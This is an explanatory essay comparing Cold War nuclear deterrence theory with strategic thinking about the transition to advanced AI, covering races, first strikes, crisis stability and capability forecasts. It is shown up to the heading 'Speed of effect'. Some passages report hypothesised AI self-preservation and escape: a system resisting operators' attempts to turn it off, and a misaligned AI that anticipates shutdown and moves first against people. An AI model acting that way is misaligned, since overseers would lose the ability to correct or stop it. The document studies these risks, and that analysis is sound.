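# Strategy for the transition to advanced AI, compared with classical strategic studies

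## What are the two bodies of thought being compared?

Strategic studies is the academic and policy field that examines how force and threats of force serve political ends. Its questions are old, but its nuclear branch began in 1945, after the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. In 1946 the American scholar Bernard Brodie wrote that the chief purpose of armed forces had been to win wars, but would now have to be to avert them. Over the next two decades civilian analysts developed this idea into a theory of deterrence. Many of them worked at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in California whose main client was the US Air Force. They relied largely on abstract reasoning because there had never been a war in which both sides used nuclear weapons.

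The second body of thought is much younger and has no settled name. Its contributors include philosophers, AI researchers, economists and, lately, scholars of international security. They ask how states, companies and others should act while AI comes to match and then exceed human abilities. That means studying who is building advanced AI, how fast it is improving, who will control it (if anyone does), and whether rivals might respond to a leader by racing, stealing, sabotaging, bargaining or waiting. The events that matter most to them have not happened, which is one reason they borrow heavily from the nuclear strategists, starting with their vocabulary.

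### The vocabulary of nuclear strategy

Deterrence means keeping an opponent from acting by convincing it that the act would fail or bring it more harm than the act is worth. Deterrence by denial convinces the opponent that it would probably fail, as when a state buries its missiles in hardened silos so that an attacker has little hope of destroying them. Deterrence by punishment threatens harm even if the act succeeds, as when a state that could not stop an invasion threatens to destroy the invader's cities.

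A threat of punishment is credible only if enough weapons would survive an attack to carry it out. Strategists therefore distinguish a first strike, an attack meant to disarm the opponent, from a second strike, retaliation by the forces that survive it. Bombers parked in the open on a few known airfields invite a first strike, while a missile submarine hidden in the ocean is the standard second-strike weapon. Strategists informally call a first strike "splendid" if it leaves the victim unable to retaliate, and writers on AI have revived the term.

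Mutual assured destruction (MAD) is the condition in which each side can absorb a first strike and still destroy the other. The United States and the Soviet Union reached it in the 1960s. Crisis stability is the condition in which neither side gains by attacking first in a crisis. Two states that keep all their missiles above ground and within each other's reach do not have crisis stability, because whoever fires first disarms the other. Each therefore has a reason to fire first, even if both would rather not fight.

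The security dilemma is the problem that steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe. A missile defence that one government builds as a shield may look to its neighbour like preparation to attack without fear of retaliation. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) cites the political scientist Robert Jervis's 1978 work on the idea and adds that the problem is most severe when offensive and defensive capabilities look alike.

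The distinction between preventive and pre-emptive attacks also matters for AI. A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, as when Israel bombed Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor in 1981. In a pre-emptive attack, the attacker strikes first because it believes its enemy is about to attack. The usual example is Israel's strike on Egypt's airfields in June 1967, though historians still argue about how imminent the danger was.

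### The vocabulary of the AI transition

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. Definitions differ in how capable the AI must be. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) compares AGI with the most competent humans. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, requires only human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a joint volume from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, each contributor chose a definition. The editors found that most of these definitions combined human-level performance with general scope and some degree of autonomy.

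The choice of definition can limit what a model is able to show. Abraham and colleagues begin with AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all tasks of economic or military relevance. For their model, they define AGI as a technology that brings payoffs materially different from those of present AI. That is a reasonable way to build a model, but it cannot be used to test whether human-level AI would change the balance of power, because the definition already assumes that it changes what the players stand to win.

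Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Rendall and colleagues suggest that the gap between it and people might be as wide as the gap between people and frogs or field mice. Analysts worry most about AGI leading to superintelligence through an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI and progress becomes rapid and self-reinforcing. In the simplest version, AI systems do AI research and build better AI researchers, which build the next generation sooner. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI could also improve chip design and expand chip manufacturing, and that each advance attracts more investment. Sceptics reply that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement, production and adoption, which move at their own pace.

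Speed matters strategically because it could give one actor the fourth term, a decisive strategic advantage. *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) defines this as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for "complete world domination". That means a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals and keep doing so. If AI improves slowly, rivals can catch up by copying and spying, but in an intelligence explosion, a lead of a few months might grow too large for anyone to close.

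Whether a technology gives its owner a decisive strategic advantage depends on the situation. The EA Forum's reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that would have let its owner conquer the world in the year 1000 might not do so now. The advantage also requires being able to dominate rivals, which is harder than being able to destroy them. Under MAD, each superpower could destroy the other, but neither could dominate. The United States had the only atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 and still could not dictate terms to the Soviet Union. A state with advanced AI could likewise be far ahead, and very dangerous, without holding a decisive strategic advantage. The AI itself might also hold the advantage. Bostrom's book is as much about a machine that escapes its makers' control as about a country that gets ahead of others.

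### How the AI work grew

Bostrom, a philosopher who then directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, published *Superintelligence* in July 2014. According to the summary on the Oxford Martin School's page for the book, its central comparison is with gorillas. Their fate now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and the fate of humans could come to depend on superintelligent machines in the same way. But humans have an advantage that gorillas lacked, because they make the first move. For several years after the book appeared, people at a handful of institutes did most of the work on what that move should be. In 2016 Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an early mathematical model of rival teams that skimp on safety to build advanced AI first.

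In 2018 the political scientist Allan Dafoe widened the field with a research agenda for AI governance, also from the Future of Humanity Institute. It treated the technology's likely course, the politics around it and the institutions that might govern it as parts of one subject, and invited social scientists to contribute. Few specialists in war and deterrence did, and those who wrote about AI mostly covered narrow AI, meaning systems confined to a particular domain, such as target recognition. Rendall and colleagues say that international relations scholarship on AI was still overwhelmingly about narrow AI in October 2026.

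In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a set of essays that brought the subject to Washington. *Situational Awareness* argued that AGI could plausibly arrive by 2027, and that superintelligence would quickly follow and give whoever had it an overwhelming military edge. One chapter is titled "The Free World Must Prevail". The nuclear comparison had been an academic one until that November, when the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI.

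Many security institutions then took up the subject. RAND started an initiative on the geopolitics of AGI, which later became a centre. *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, by the initiative's leaders, says policymakers must face the subject whether or not companies ever cross a clear threshold, which may turn out to be unknowable. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), under which states would deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them. The joint volume from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania followed in September 2025, with chapters by established scholars of war and deterrence such as James Fearon and Karl Mueller.

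The AI developer OpenAI also contributed a paper, *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026). It draws on interviews with senior national security leaders to discuss deterrence, the resources behind national power, and governments' ability to understand what is happening around them. CNAS published its study that August.

The newcomers drew only partly on earlier work. Abraham and colleagues build on the 2016 race model but mention Dafoe's agenda only in a footnote. Funding connects the two generations more visibly than citations do. The front matter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues lists gifts to RAND's AGI initiative made or recommended by Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, both long-standing funders of work on AI risk. RAND states there that donors have no influence over findings.

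### Five problems

Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND published the most useful overview of the questions, a list of five "hard national security problems", in February 2025. A month later, Mitre presented the list to a subcommittee of the US Senate Armed Services Committee in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025). He asked the senators what the government would do if a company announced a model that could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 percent of humans.

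| Problem | What might happen | Mitre's example |
|---|---|---|
| Wonder weapons | AGI suddenly yields a weapon that gives its first owner a decisive edge | A "splendid first cyber strike" that disables the victim's ability to strike back in cyberspace |
| Systemic shifts | AGI changes what makes states powerful | Hiding forces becomes easier or harder relative to finding them |
| Empowered nonexperts | AGI coaches people without training in building dangerous weapons | A "malicious mentor" for virulent malware |
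| Artificial entities | AGI acts as an independent player | A system that resists its operators' attempts to turn it off |
| Instability | The pursuit of AGI itself leads to conflict | A government misjudges how close a rival is and acts first |

Nuclear strategy has the most to offer on wonder weapons and instability. Mitre's cyber example is a classic first strike carried out on computer networks, and the danger of misjudging a rival is the concern behind the idea of crisis stability. Mitre stresses that what governments believe about AGI could matter as much as what it can do. A false belief that a rival is about to win might be enough to start a fight.

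The history of military innovation is the better guide to systemic shifts. Mitre draws on Michael Horowitz's work to argue that adopting a technology well tends to matter more than inventing it first, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of a race with a single finishing line. CNAS likewise argues that a state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth, power and influence at a lower cost than the alternatives, and that it could sometimes fail to do so. Both list military capabilities and loss of control among their mechanisms, but CNAS adds economic growth, influence over the world's information and the domestic political upheaval that AGI might cause.

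Fears about empowered nonexperts resemble older ones about proliferation and terrorism. Artificial entities have no close counterpart in the nuclear canon, because a warhead has no aims of its own. Rendall and colleagues nevertheless extend the canon to them by describing a security dilemma between people and a misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from those its makers intended. People fear that the AI will gain the upper hand, the AI anticipates that they will shut it down, and each side may have a reason to move first.

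All five problems change depending on whether there is a race and who is in it. Much of this literature assumes that the United States and China are in the same race. CNAS, however, finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is not the "North Star" that it is for Silicon Valley. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as competing on other kinds of progress, partly because of constraints on their industry. The two countries' leaders also discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks.

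### What AI can do at the end of 2026

AI systems now do long stretches of skilled technical work on their own. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures this with a "time horizon", the time people take to complete software tasks that an AI has a 50 percent chance of solving (Fithian, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, 2026). On METR's original plot, the length of task that leading models could complete doubled every four months. In November 2026 METR added far longer and more open-ended tasks and found some capabilities still growing exponentially (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). The update itself, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Models are weaker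 at tasks that need judgment. In the same round of tests, METR's staff found none of the evaluations that AI models designed for them useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments (Newsroom America, 2026). AI is also speeding up AI research. METR found that capabilities at the developer Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounts for most of the gain (summarised in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026).

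The first step in the feedback loop behind an intelligence explosion is therefore no longer hypothetical. Claims that the loop will continue to superintelligence, and claims about how states would behave if it did, are still forecasts. Outsiders can see only part of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. A rival government trying to judge how far ahead Anthropic is would lack the same evidence.

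Forecasters disagree sharply about the visible part. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect that in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down, a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human team and no AI. They put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. They also report that less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model gave the present pace under a 4 percent chance, which shows that progress quickly outpaced their forecasts and that their models tracked it only loosely. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares such extrapolations with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolations imply task lengths 33 times those seen in practice at OpenAI and 41 times those at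 Google.

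## How did the nuclear strategists reason, and on what assumptions?

Forecasting was a weak point for the nuclear strategists too. In the late 1950s, some RAND analysts reviewed early claims about missiles and aircraft. Their colleague Albert Wohlstetter reported in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958) that the errors were large and almost always optimistic. The estimated cost of one missile had risen from about $35,000 in 1949 to some $2 million in 1957. But the strategists did know roughly what a nuclear explosion does to a city or an airfield, from Hiroshima, Nagasaki and a long run of tests, and most of their arguments start from that knowledge.

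### Brodie on retaliation

Brodie (1946) argued in *Implications for Military Policy* that the atomic bomb differed from earlier weapons in its speed. Ordinary explosives could wreck a city just as thoroughly, but only after a long air campaign, while the bomb might end a war between great powers in days. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the bomb, called it a weapon for aggressors. Brodie answered that this was true only if the aggressor had no need to fear retaliation. A state that expected to lose its own cities a few hours or days later would gain little by attacking first, even if it went on to win. This reasoning underlies his remark about averting wars, and it led him to advise the United States to guarantee its ability to retaliate before doing anything else.

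Brodie thought a good chance of retaliation was enough to deter an attack, as was the mere belief that there was one: "The prediction is more important than the fact." He also thought it made little difference which side had more bombs, since both would suffer incalculable destruction. He never claimed that the bomb made war impossible. He thought it would encourage aggression if one side could use it without fear of retaliation, and that a concealed monopoly was among the worst situations imaginable. This could happen if states agreed to give up the bomb and one of them cheated, perhaps only because it feared that the others were cheating.

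### Wohlstetter on forces that survive

By 1958 many politicians and commentators took retaliation for granted. The journalist Richard Rovere wrote that even if the Russians had ten thousand warheads, with a missile for each, and the United States had ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers, only an insane adventurer would attack. Wohlstetter calculated that even if the ten bombers were at ten separate points, in shelters that could withstand anything short of being inside the crater, a bomber's chance of surviving the attack on it would be about one in a million. In Rovere's example, then, the United States would not have Brodie's "good chance" of retaliation, even though it had bombs that could have killed millions.

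A count of weapons is a poor guide to second-strike strength. Wohlstetter listed six hurdles for a retaliatory force. It must be affordable and safe to operate in peacetime, survive the attack, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get through the defences there, and destroy its targets even if the enemy has built shelters. A weapon that does well at one hurdle often does badly at another. Submarines are hard to find but hard to send orders to, and their small missiles carry little to confuse enemy radar. Five half-megaton weapons might kill half the people in a city of 900,000 without shelters, but it would take about 60 if the city had good blast shelters and over a thousand if it had deep rock shelters.

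RAND called this kind of work systems analysis. Wartime operations research had mostly taken equipment as given and looked for the best way to use it. Systems analysts compared combinations of aircraft, bases, tankers and warning networks that a government might buy, and estimated what each would achieve for the same money. They also assumed that the enemy would choose the attack that suited it best. Wohlstetter complained that his contemporaries preferred to imagine Soviet bombers flying over the Arctic into the waiting radar, and he called such plans "Western-preferred-Soviet strategies". Assuming a better Soviet plan changed the results. A squadron of heavy bombers cost perhaps half a billion dollars over five years, and one missile costing $16 million might destroy it on the ground. The defender could not solve this problem by buying more such squadrons, because the attacker could add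 missiles for far less money.

He also did not think that the prospect of terrible losses guaranteed deterrence, which he called "a matter of comparative risks". The Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million citizens in the Second World War and recovered. Soviet leaders who faced defeat in a smaller war, or revolt in Eastern Europe, might judge a surprise attack to be the smaller risk.

### A worked example of crisis stability

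A calculation with invented numbers shows why survivable forces matter so much. Suppose a state loses 100 if it is struck first, 40 if it strikes first, and nothing if there is peace. Let *p* be the probability that its rival is about to attack. If the state waits, it loses 100*p* on average. If it strikes, it loses 40 whether or not the rival was about to attack. Even a state with no hostile aims therefore does better to strike when 100*p* exceeds 40, that is, when it thinks the chance of an attack is above 40 percent.

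If the rival moves its missiles into submarines, a first strike no longer disarms it. The rival retaliates with its surviving missiles, and the state's loss from striking first is now 95. The threshold for striking first rises to 95 percent, so the state will wait through almost any alarm. The rival is safer because the state no longer has a reason to strike in panic.

Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) gives a more general rule, in which a state compares its loss from mistakenly attacking with its loss from mistakenly holding back. Here the two losses are 40 and 60 in the first case, and 95 and 5 in the second, which gives the same thresholds. The rule can also account for Wohlstetter's point about comparative risks. If peace is going badly and the state loses 20 from it, waiting looks worse and the thresholds fall.

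| Cost of striking first | Threshold if peace costs 0 | Threshold if peace costs 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 (rival's forces vulnerable) | 40% | 25% |
| 95 (rival's forces survive) | 95% | about 94% |

A bad peace makes a large difference when the rival's forces are vulnerable and hardly any when they are not.

The analysis so far has considered only one side's reasoning. To show what happens when both sides reason, Schelling imagines going downstairs at night with a gun and meeting a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to. Schelling wanted to know whether two people who calculate correctly could still increase each other's fear in this way.

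In Schelling's simplest model, worrying about the other side's worries gives neither side an extra reason to attack. He scored peace at 1 for each side, a successful surprise attack at 0.5, being the victim of one at −0.5, and simultaneous attack at 0. He also gave each side a probability, known to both, of attacking irrationally or by accident. When that probability is 20 percent on both sides, holding back is worth 0.64 and attacking only 0.4, so both hold back. If it passes 50 percent for either side, both attack at once. Each side can therefore see whether the probability of an irrational or accidental attack is high enough to justify a strike, without having to guess at the other's fears.

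The spiral appears once warning systems can make mistakes. A radar crew may mistake a seagull for an attacking plane, or the reverse. A government that grows more afraid will accept weaker evidence of an attack, which makes it more likely to "retaliate" after a false alarm. Its rival notices and accepts weaker evidence too. Each side's probability of attacking rises with the other's, though neither has decided on war.

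It follows that a state may gain by visibly reducing its own ability to attack by surprise, or by paying for its enemy's warning system. Schelling compares the two states to distrustful business partners who keep separate padlocks on a shared vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him. Schelling also saw that fear of surprise attack could turn the usual case for fewer missiles into a case for more. Suppose each side has 20 missiles, and each missile has an even chance of destroying one of the enemy's. A first strike would leave the victim with 10 on average, which may be too few to deter an attack. If each side had 200, the victim would be left with 100.

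These ideas spread quickly. In *On Escalation and Deterrence*, Pool (1961) described a literature in which vulnerable first-strike weapons were already "the villains of the piece".

### Schelling on threats

Schelling treated surprise attack as one part of a broader subject, which he described as bargaining. He argued that in most conflicts, what one side can get depends on what the other chooses to do, and both want to avoid the worst outcomes. Workers who strike, for example, want concessions without bankrupting their employer, and the threat of a strike may be enough to win them. Schelling made light use of game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on other people's choices. In 1960 he wrote that its promise in international strategy was "so far unfulfilled", and that it had helped mainly to formulate problems and clarify concepts. Much of his book uses examples about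 children, gangsters and motorists.

The central difficulty is that a threat is hard to believe when carrying it out would also hurt the person making it. One remedy is commitment, which means giving up the ability to back down, as an army does when it burns the bridges behind it. Schelling concluded that information, freedom of action and even a clear head can be handicaps. A negotiator who has no authority to make concessions may get better terms than one who does. The secret ballot protects voters from intimidation because they cannot prove how they voted.

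No government can credibly commit itself to suicide over a modest provocation, though, and Schelling's answer was "the threat that leaves something to chance". Suppose two people are in a rowing boat and one threatens to tip it over unless the other rows. She won't believe him, but if he starts rocking the boat, she may well pick up the oars. He never has to decide to drown them both, because the rocking creates a risk that neither of them fully controls. Schelling thought that Western troops in Europe worked partly in this way. They might be unable to stop a Soviet army, but the Soviet leaders knew that a war against them could escalate out of control.

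A state can use a shared risk to compel as well as to deter. It can deter by making a threat and waiting, but to make an opponent undo something it has already done, it usually has to start the punishment and continue until the opponent complies. Certain disaster would not work for this, but a 1 percent risk of disaster each week might be bearable for long enough to make the opponent comply. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling named this kind of compulsion "compellence" and built a general account of coercion around the power to hurt.

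The argument assumes that governments do not wholly control events. It is also hard to test. Schelling wrote that a state that provokes a crisis without starting a war has little reason to lower its estimate of the danger, just as someone who survives a turn at Russian roulette has little reason to decide that the game is safe.

### Kahn on escalation

Herman Kahn, a physicist at RAND, argued that deterrence must prevent three things: a direct attack on one's own country, extreme provocations short of that (such as an attack on Western Europe), and lesser aggression. A threat of mutual destruction prevents only the first. In 1960 Kahn imagined the Soviet Union slowly increasing pressure on West Berlin. American negotiators would hint at something very violent but would be afraid to spell it out, "for nothing that they could spell out would be credible". If neither side dares to start a nuclear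 war, each is freer to act aggressively below that level. Scholars now call this the stability-instability paradox.

Kahn tested ideas by taking them to extremes. *Herman Kahn*, a collection of excerpts edited by John Wohlstetter (2010), reproduces his six requirements for a deterrent, which are that it be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, hard to set off by accident, and controllable. Kahn then imagined a Doomsday Machine that would automatically destroy the world if an enemy crossed a stated line. The machine does well on most of these requirements, but he rejected it, chiefly because nobody could control it. He preferred forces and civil defences that would let the United States fight a nuclear war and recover, since only such a country could credibly threaten to start one on an ally's behalf. These preparations create a security dilemma, because Soviet leaders who feared a first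 strike would have more reason to launch their own, as in the worked example.

Kahn's 1965 book *On Escalation* examined how a crisis develops once it has begun. His *The Concept of Escalation* (1970) says that either side could usually win by increasing its effort if the other did not respond. Fear of the response therefore holds each side back more than the drawbacks of the step itself, and the contest becomes a "competition in risk-taking". *On War and Violence, Real and Abstract* (Rosenblatt, 1965) summarises Kahn's ladder of possible steps, which has 44 rungs divided into groups by six thresholds. According to The New York Review of Books, the Cuban missile crisis sits at rung 9 and all-out "spasm" war at rung 44. Its reviewer called the whole scheme "global chicken-playing". The first use of nuclear weapons comes at rung 15, as Prospect noted when the war in Ukraine revived interest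 in the ladder.

Kahn's ladder was a list of options, which he called a "methodological device", and he insisted that a crisis need not follow any particular path up it. He cared most about the line between using nuclear weapons and not using them, because no other limit was so clear to both sides once fighting had started, and he expected that two or three uses would badly weaken it. In the same year, Brodie (1965) argued in *Escalation and the Nuclear Option* that a limited use of nuclear weapons might check escalation. The two men had worked in the same building with the same concepts, but they disagreed about how people would behave when frightened, which those concepts did not help them predict.

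### What the arguments took for granted

Most of these calculations treat a state as one person with one set of preferences. The strategists knew this was a simplification. Schelling wrote that even an orderly government is an "imperfect decision system", whose choice in a crisis may depend on who is in the room and which studies are finished. His theory of threats relies on this disorder as the source of chance, but includes it only as a probability. It does not specify which officials will panic or what they will want.

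Schelling assumed that opponents were rational because the assumption was "productive", in that an analyst can work out what a calculating opponent would do by asking what he would do himself. He left for later the question of whether the results described real behaviour or caricatured it. Arms Control Wonk's *Herman Kahn* (2009) calls the literature on escalation "deeply flawed" because it rests on rational choice.

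The strategists' assumption of two players reflected the world of 1946. Brodie observed that there were only two or three first-rank powers, so each knew its main rival and no attacker could hope to stay anonymous. Allies complicated this assumption almost at once. Wohlstetter warned that missiles jointly controlled by several NATO governments might never be fired, because the governments would have to agree within minutes on what ambiguous evidence meant.

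The strategists' assumptions about weapons were their best founded, though they measured their own side's weapons far better than the enemy's. The physicist Patrick Blackett, a Nobel laureate with wartime experience of military research, wrote in 1956 that it was fairly safe to disregard the possibility of a secret invention that would overturn public calculations. A few pages later he dismissed as unlikely a report that hydrogen bombs could be made small enough for an intercontinental missile. The report was true, and as Wohlstetter pointed out, it invalidated Blackett's calculations. American officials, by contrast, overestimated Soviet weapons. They forecast that the Soviet Union would have well over a hundred intercontinental missiles in the early 1960s, but in September 1961 US intelligence, using satellite photographs, put the number of launchers at 10 to 25. The higher forecasts gave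 Wohlstetter's case for protecting bombers much of its urgency, though the case did not depend on them.

### Critics and tests

Anatol Rapoport, a mathematician at the University of Michigan who worked on game theory, made the best-known attack on the strategists' rigour in *Strategy and Conscience* (1964). He argued that a figure such as a 40 percent chance of nuclear war was somebody's feeling presented as a measurement, because there was no record of nuclear wars from which to estimate it, as insurers have for house fires. He also thought that the calculations trained people to see the other side only as an enemy to outwit. For him, the most important lesson of game theory was that two players who each calculate correctly can both end up worse off than two who trust each other. *Chicken a la Kahn* (1965), his review of *On Escalation*, continued the argument, and the National War College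 reprinted the review for its courses.

Kahn defended the use of numbers by arguing that analyses without them were no less misleading, and that numbers at least let people communicate their intuitions accurately. The worked example suggests that this defense works for some conclusions but not others. The 40 percent figure is worthless as a fact about any real government. But the threshold rises whenever the cost of striking first rises, whatever figures are used, and that was the conclusion the strategists most wanted to establish. Rapoport's objection seriously weakens Kahn's comparisons of how many millions might die under different policies, but it weakens the case for survivable forces much less.

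In *Deadly Logic* (1966), the political scientist Philip Green criticized the strategists' premises. He argued that systems analysts took great care over ranges and yields while slipping in political judgments without evidence, above all that Soviet leaders would attack if the odds were good enough. *The Delicate Balance of Terror* is open to this charge, because it discusses at length what a Soviet attack could do but says very little about whether anyone in Moscow wanted one. The usual reply is that forces take a decade to build and intentions can change overnight, so a prudent planner prepares for what an enemy could do. That rule is reasonable for protecting one's own bombers, but a state that applied it to everything would have to treat every rival as a future aggressor.

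Robert Jervis examined the consequences of that habit in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). Threats restrain a greedy opponent but provoke a frightened one, and leaders are bad at telling which they face. They tend to interpret ambiguous evidence in light of what they already believe, and to assume that their own peaceful intentions are obvious. Schelling's model of surprise attack left out this problem by assuming that each player knows exactly how likely the other is to attack without good reason. If they misperceive each other, two states that would both be safe under the 40 percent rule can each believe that the other has exceeded the threshold.

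In 1979 Jervis sorted the work on deterrence into three waves. Brodie and his contemporaries wrote just after the Second World War and had little immediate influence. Schelling, Wohlstetter and Kahn then produced the theory most people now associate with deterrence. In the 1970s a third group began to test that theory against history. Jeffrey Knopf later added a fourth wave, the work after the Cold War on deterring terrorists and small hostile states.

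The best-known work of the third wave is *Deterrence in American Foreign Policy* (1974), in which Alexander George and Richard Smoke examined eleven crises from the Berlin blockade of 1948 to Cuba in 1962. They found that challengers seldom ignored a threat outright and more often worked around it, with a quick seizure before anyone could react, a small probe that they could call off, or slow pressure that never quite justified a violent response. Kahn had described that last method in his Berlin example. Deterrence theorists had written much less about why governments want to challenge the status quo, and George and Smoke thought that inducements might sometimes work better than threats.

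Statistical studies followed, including one in 1984 by Paul Huth and Bruce Russett. They collected 54 cases between 1900 and 1980 in which a state tried to protect another from an attack that seemed close, and judged that deterrence had succeeded in 31. They found that the local balance of forces and the ties between protector and protected mattered, while nuclear weapons made little difference. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein reexamined the cases and rejected most of them because they could not find evidence that the supposed attacker had meant to attack or that the defender had tried to deter it. Their own case studies emphasized leaders whose troubles at home pushed them into challenges they would have ruled out if they had calculated coolly. Christopher Achen and Duncan Snidal replied in 1989 that historians who study crises are bound to find failures, because no crisis occurs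 when deterrence works well.

That last point is hard to answer. It defends the theory against the case studies, but it also means that most of the theory's successes can't be observed. None of this research tests the central claim that the prospect of retaliation prevents nuclear war between states that can destroy each other. The long peace between the superpowers is consistent with that claim, but also with luck, as Schelling's remark about Russian roulette implies.

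### Did the theorists shape policy?

The strategists had access to power. In the early 1950s a RAND team under Wohlstetter showed how exposed American bombers were at bases near the Soviet Union, and the Air Force brought many of them home and kept the foreign bases mainly for refuelling. In 1961 RAND analysts moved into the Pentagon under Robert McNamara, the new defense secretary, and brought systems analysis with them. Kahn also noticed a change in his audiences, whom he used to ask what the president would do if the Soviets struck only New York. In a passage that John Wohlstetter reprints, Kahn recalled that around 1960 most people chose a massive response, but by 1965 the overwhelming majority wanted the president to call Moscow on the hot line.

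Bruce Kuklick argued in *Blind Oracles* (2006) that such influence was mostly superficial, and that officials used the theorists' ideas to justify decisions they had already made. Much evidence supports him. A retrospective by Brodie, excerpted by the bookseller AbeBooks, traces *The Delicate Balance of Terror* to Wohlstetter's "frustration with the Air Force". The Navy was building missile submarines before Wohlstetter's article appeared. The first integrated American war plan, which took effect in 1961, provided for one enormous attack on the Soviet Union, China and Eastern Europe, with none of the bargaining that Schelling had in mind. People could also use the same text for quite different ends. Wohlstetter had warned against confusing deterrence with matching the enemy's weapons, yet an Air & Space Forces Magazine article, also titled *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, cited him in support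 of a deterrent that was "overwhelming — not marginal".

Schelling advised John McNaughton, an assistant secretary of defense, on the Vietnam War and especially on the bombing of North Vietnam that began in 1965, according to Military Strategy Magazine's *On Schelling and the Fallacy of Positive Doctrines*. The campaign looked like compellence in practice, meant to inflict gradually increasing pain until the other side gave way. But according to Fred Kaplan's history of the strategists, *The Wizards of Armageddon* (1983), Schelling and McNaughton could not work out what the bombing should make Hanoi do, or how anyone would know that it had worked. Schelling's one firm piece of advice was to stop the bombing if it did not succeed within three weeks, but it went on for more than three years.

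## How far does the nuclear analogy hold for advanced AI?

Schelling developed his ideas about coercion mainly with nuclear crises in mind, and they gave him little help with North Vietnam. Writers on AI take these ideas even further from their original setting by applying them to a technology that is not in itself a weapon. Whether the ideas hold for AI depends on which features of nuclear weapons they relied on and whether AI shares those features.

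| Feature | Atomic bomb | Advanced AI | Does the analogy hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility of the threshold | A test releases debris that aircraft can collect | No physical trace, and perhaps no clear moment | Only for the years before the first test |
| Speed of effect | Destroyed two cities three days apart, but large arsenals took years | Disputed, from a few years to decades | Unclear |
| Developers | A few governments | Mostly private companies | Weakly |
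| Civilian and military uses | Dedicated sites that inspectors can visit | Often the same software | Weakly |
| Ease of copying | Designs are easy to steal, but the material is hard to make | A trained model is a file, though running it takes many chips | Partly |
| Goals of its own | None | Possible | No |

### Visibility of the threshold

On 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union secretly tested its first atomic bomb in Kazakhstan. Over the following weeks, British and American weather aircraft with special paper filters collected radioactive debris from the explosion. Iskander Rehman, who recounts this in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, notes that some senior officials in Washington did not believe the Soviets had tested a bomb until they saw other intelligence. Rehman doubts that governments will have a comparable way to detect the deployment of the first superintelligence.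 He expects them to recognise it late and gradually, especially if it does not resemble human intelligence.

There is no agreed way to tell when an AI system poses a strategic risk. Experts in a discussion summarised by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) thought benchmark scores were a poor guide, and preferred to ask whether a system could automate much of research and development, work alone for long periods, or change military outcomes. Those are better questions, but a system can do each of these things to varying degrees, whereas a bomb either explodes or doesn't. CNAS warns that AGI's emergence may be neither discrete nor observable, and advises Washington to track the inputs to AGI as well as the performance of leading systems. The inputs are easier to track because satellites can photograph a data centre and its power lines, although they cannot show what the computers inside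 are training.

This comparison overstates how much governments knew about each other's nuclear progress, though. The filters detected the Soviet bomb only after it was tested, and American intelligence had badly misjudged the work that led up to it. Three weeks after the test, a CIA memorandum still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb. American scientists had earlier raced against Germany, which had decided in 1942 not to attempt a bomb on an industrial scale. The Allies did not learn how little the Germans had achieved until late 1944. AI today looks more like those years, when governments often guessed wrong about each other's progress, than like the settled standoff of the 1960s.

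In their chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe assume that breakthroughs towards AGI will be fairly transparent, because companies lead the work and have commercial reasons to publicise it. But companies publicise products more readily than the internal systems that speed up their research, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment show. A state that threatened to sabotage a rival for reaching some threshold would need to know when the rival had reached it.

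### Speed of effect

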